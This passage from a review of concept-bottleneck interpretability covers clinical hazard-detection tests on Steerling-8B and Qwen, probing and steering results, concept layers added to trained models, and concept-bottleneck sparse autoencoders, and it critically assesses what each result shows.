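The comparison model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, has no concept layer. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a linear probe trained on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. In what Basu and colleagues call a "knowledge-action gap," a model's activations can contain the information needed for a correct answer even when its replies are wrong, and changing those activations may not correct the replies.

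The most successful intervention tested on Qwen used the average difference between its activations for detected and missed hazards. Adding a large multiple of this difference while the model wrote corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards, but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had correctly detected. This improved detection overall, though about three quarters of the original misses remained.

The gap is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points the researchers report. They subtracted a detection rate of 45% from an AUC of 98.2%, which is on a different scale. When they searched the replies for a wider range of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%. The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of the text, and called every doctor-written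 case a hazard, would reach an AUC of about 83%.

The researchers trained the probe on Qwen, so the result does not show that Steerling's activations contained the same information. They attribute Steerling's failure to its sparse concept activations, 99.92% of which were below 0.01, and suggest that the model routes information around the named concepts. Sparsity alone is weak evidence for this, because the other 0.08% amounts to about 27 concepts per case, and a short message should not involve many more.

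The chosen hazard concepts had an average activation of 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones, so they barely differed between the cases the researchers were trying to correct and the rest. The concept list may be part of the reason. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues say the library is general and only about 8% medical. The test also seems to have used the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

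The test therefore gives no evidence that a doctor could correct Steerling's triage through its named concepts. It also doesn't show whether the information about hazards was in the unnamed parts or missing from the model.

### Adding concepts to an existing model

Because training a new language model is expensive, some researchers add concepts to one that is already trained. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) insert a fixed layer between two existing layers. They run a text about each concept through the model's earlier layers to get one vector per concept. The new layer measures how strongly a text's hidden state points along each of these vectors, then rebuilds a hidden state from those scores alone.

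The test used a small model that turns sentences into vectors for a classifier. The model's hidden state has 384 numbers, and an algorithm chose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories. The state rebuilt from these concepts can vary in at most 100 independent directions, so the concept layer discards the rest. No information can bypass the layer through an unnamed channel. A short training phase then adapts the later layers to the lost information.

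Adding concept layers hardly changed accuracy. When sorting news articles by topic, the original model was 91.6% accurate, and the versions with concept layers were 91.8% to 91.9% accurate. Across three datasets, the altered models agreed with the original on 93% to 99% of texts.

This accuracy does not show that the model uses the concepts for their meaning. The rebuilt hidden state depends only on the space the 100 vectors span, so another 100 vectors spanning the same space would give exactly the same predictions under different names. This is a version of the linearity problem that Tapli and colleagues found in image CBMs. A user can still change a concept's score, for example by lowering "politics" before a model assesses a credit application, but Bidusa and Markovitch present such interventions only as a proof of concept.

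The other approach starts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. For activations v, it computes

z = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b,

where E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets many values to zero. Training minimises the squared error between v and v̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, will represent one recognisable thing. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so people have to name them afterward.

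In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined 65,536 features learned from an image encoder. They scored how well each feature matched a named concept, and how reliably turning up the feature made a vision-language model name that concept when shown a blank white image. Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both, close to the 17.0% expected if the two scores were unrelated. A feature that matches a named concept well is therefore hardly more likely than others to control the output. The features covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words.

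The method deletes the features with the lowest combined scores and adds units for concepts the user has named. It trains the new units to match their concepts, to help rebuild the activations, and to keep their values when the rebuilt activations pass through the encoder again. On average, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Deleting low-scoring features raises the average score even if the remaining features stay the same, so the deletion may account for part of the gain.

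These tests used image encoders connected to models that write captions or generate images. The most comparable evidence from a text-only model is less encouraging. Basu and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Qwen's activations and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 features to the values they typically have when the model detects a hazard corrected no mistakes and lost no correct detections. They trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases, so a better one might do more.

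### What researchers have tested on text

The evidence about where concepts are encoded is much thinner for language models than for image classifiers.

| Claim | Language models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A unit predicts its concept in new examples | Supported for Steerling-8B, using machine-made labels | Supported, often using human labels |
| A unit contains only its concept | No leakage scores for Steerling-8B | Often false, especially after joint training |
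| A unit responds to the part of the input that shows its concept | No direct test for Steerling-8B | Often false for birds, better with varied data or marked regions |
| Overwriting a concept corrects mistakes | No better than random concepts in the clinical test | Often true, but leakage can make corrections harmful |

The theory of reasoning shortcuts does not directly apply to language models either. Its main theorems assume that the concepts determine the label, but in a language model the label is the next word, which no list of concepts determines.

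Locality would be fairly easy to test in Steerling-8B. Researchers could adapt Raman and colleagues' masking test by hiding either the words that express a concept or the same number of unrelated words. Steerling was trained on text with hidden words, so this should disrupt it less than black patches may have disrupted the image encoders. The developers already have word-level concept labels for about 400 million tokens, which they used to train steering. Researchers could use these labels to choose which words to hide.
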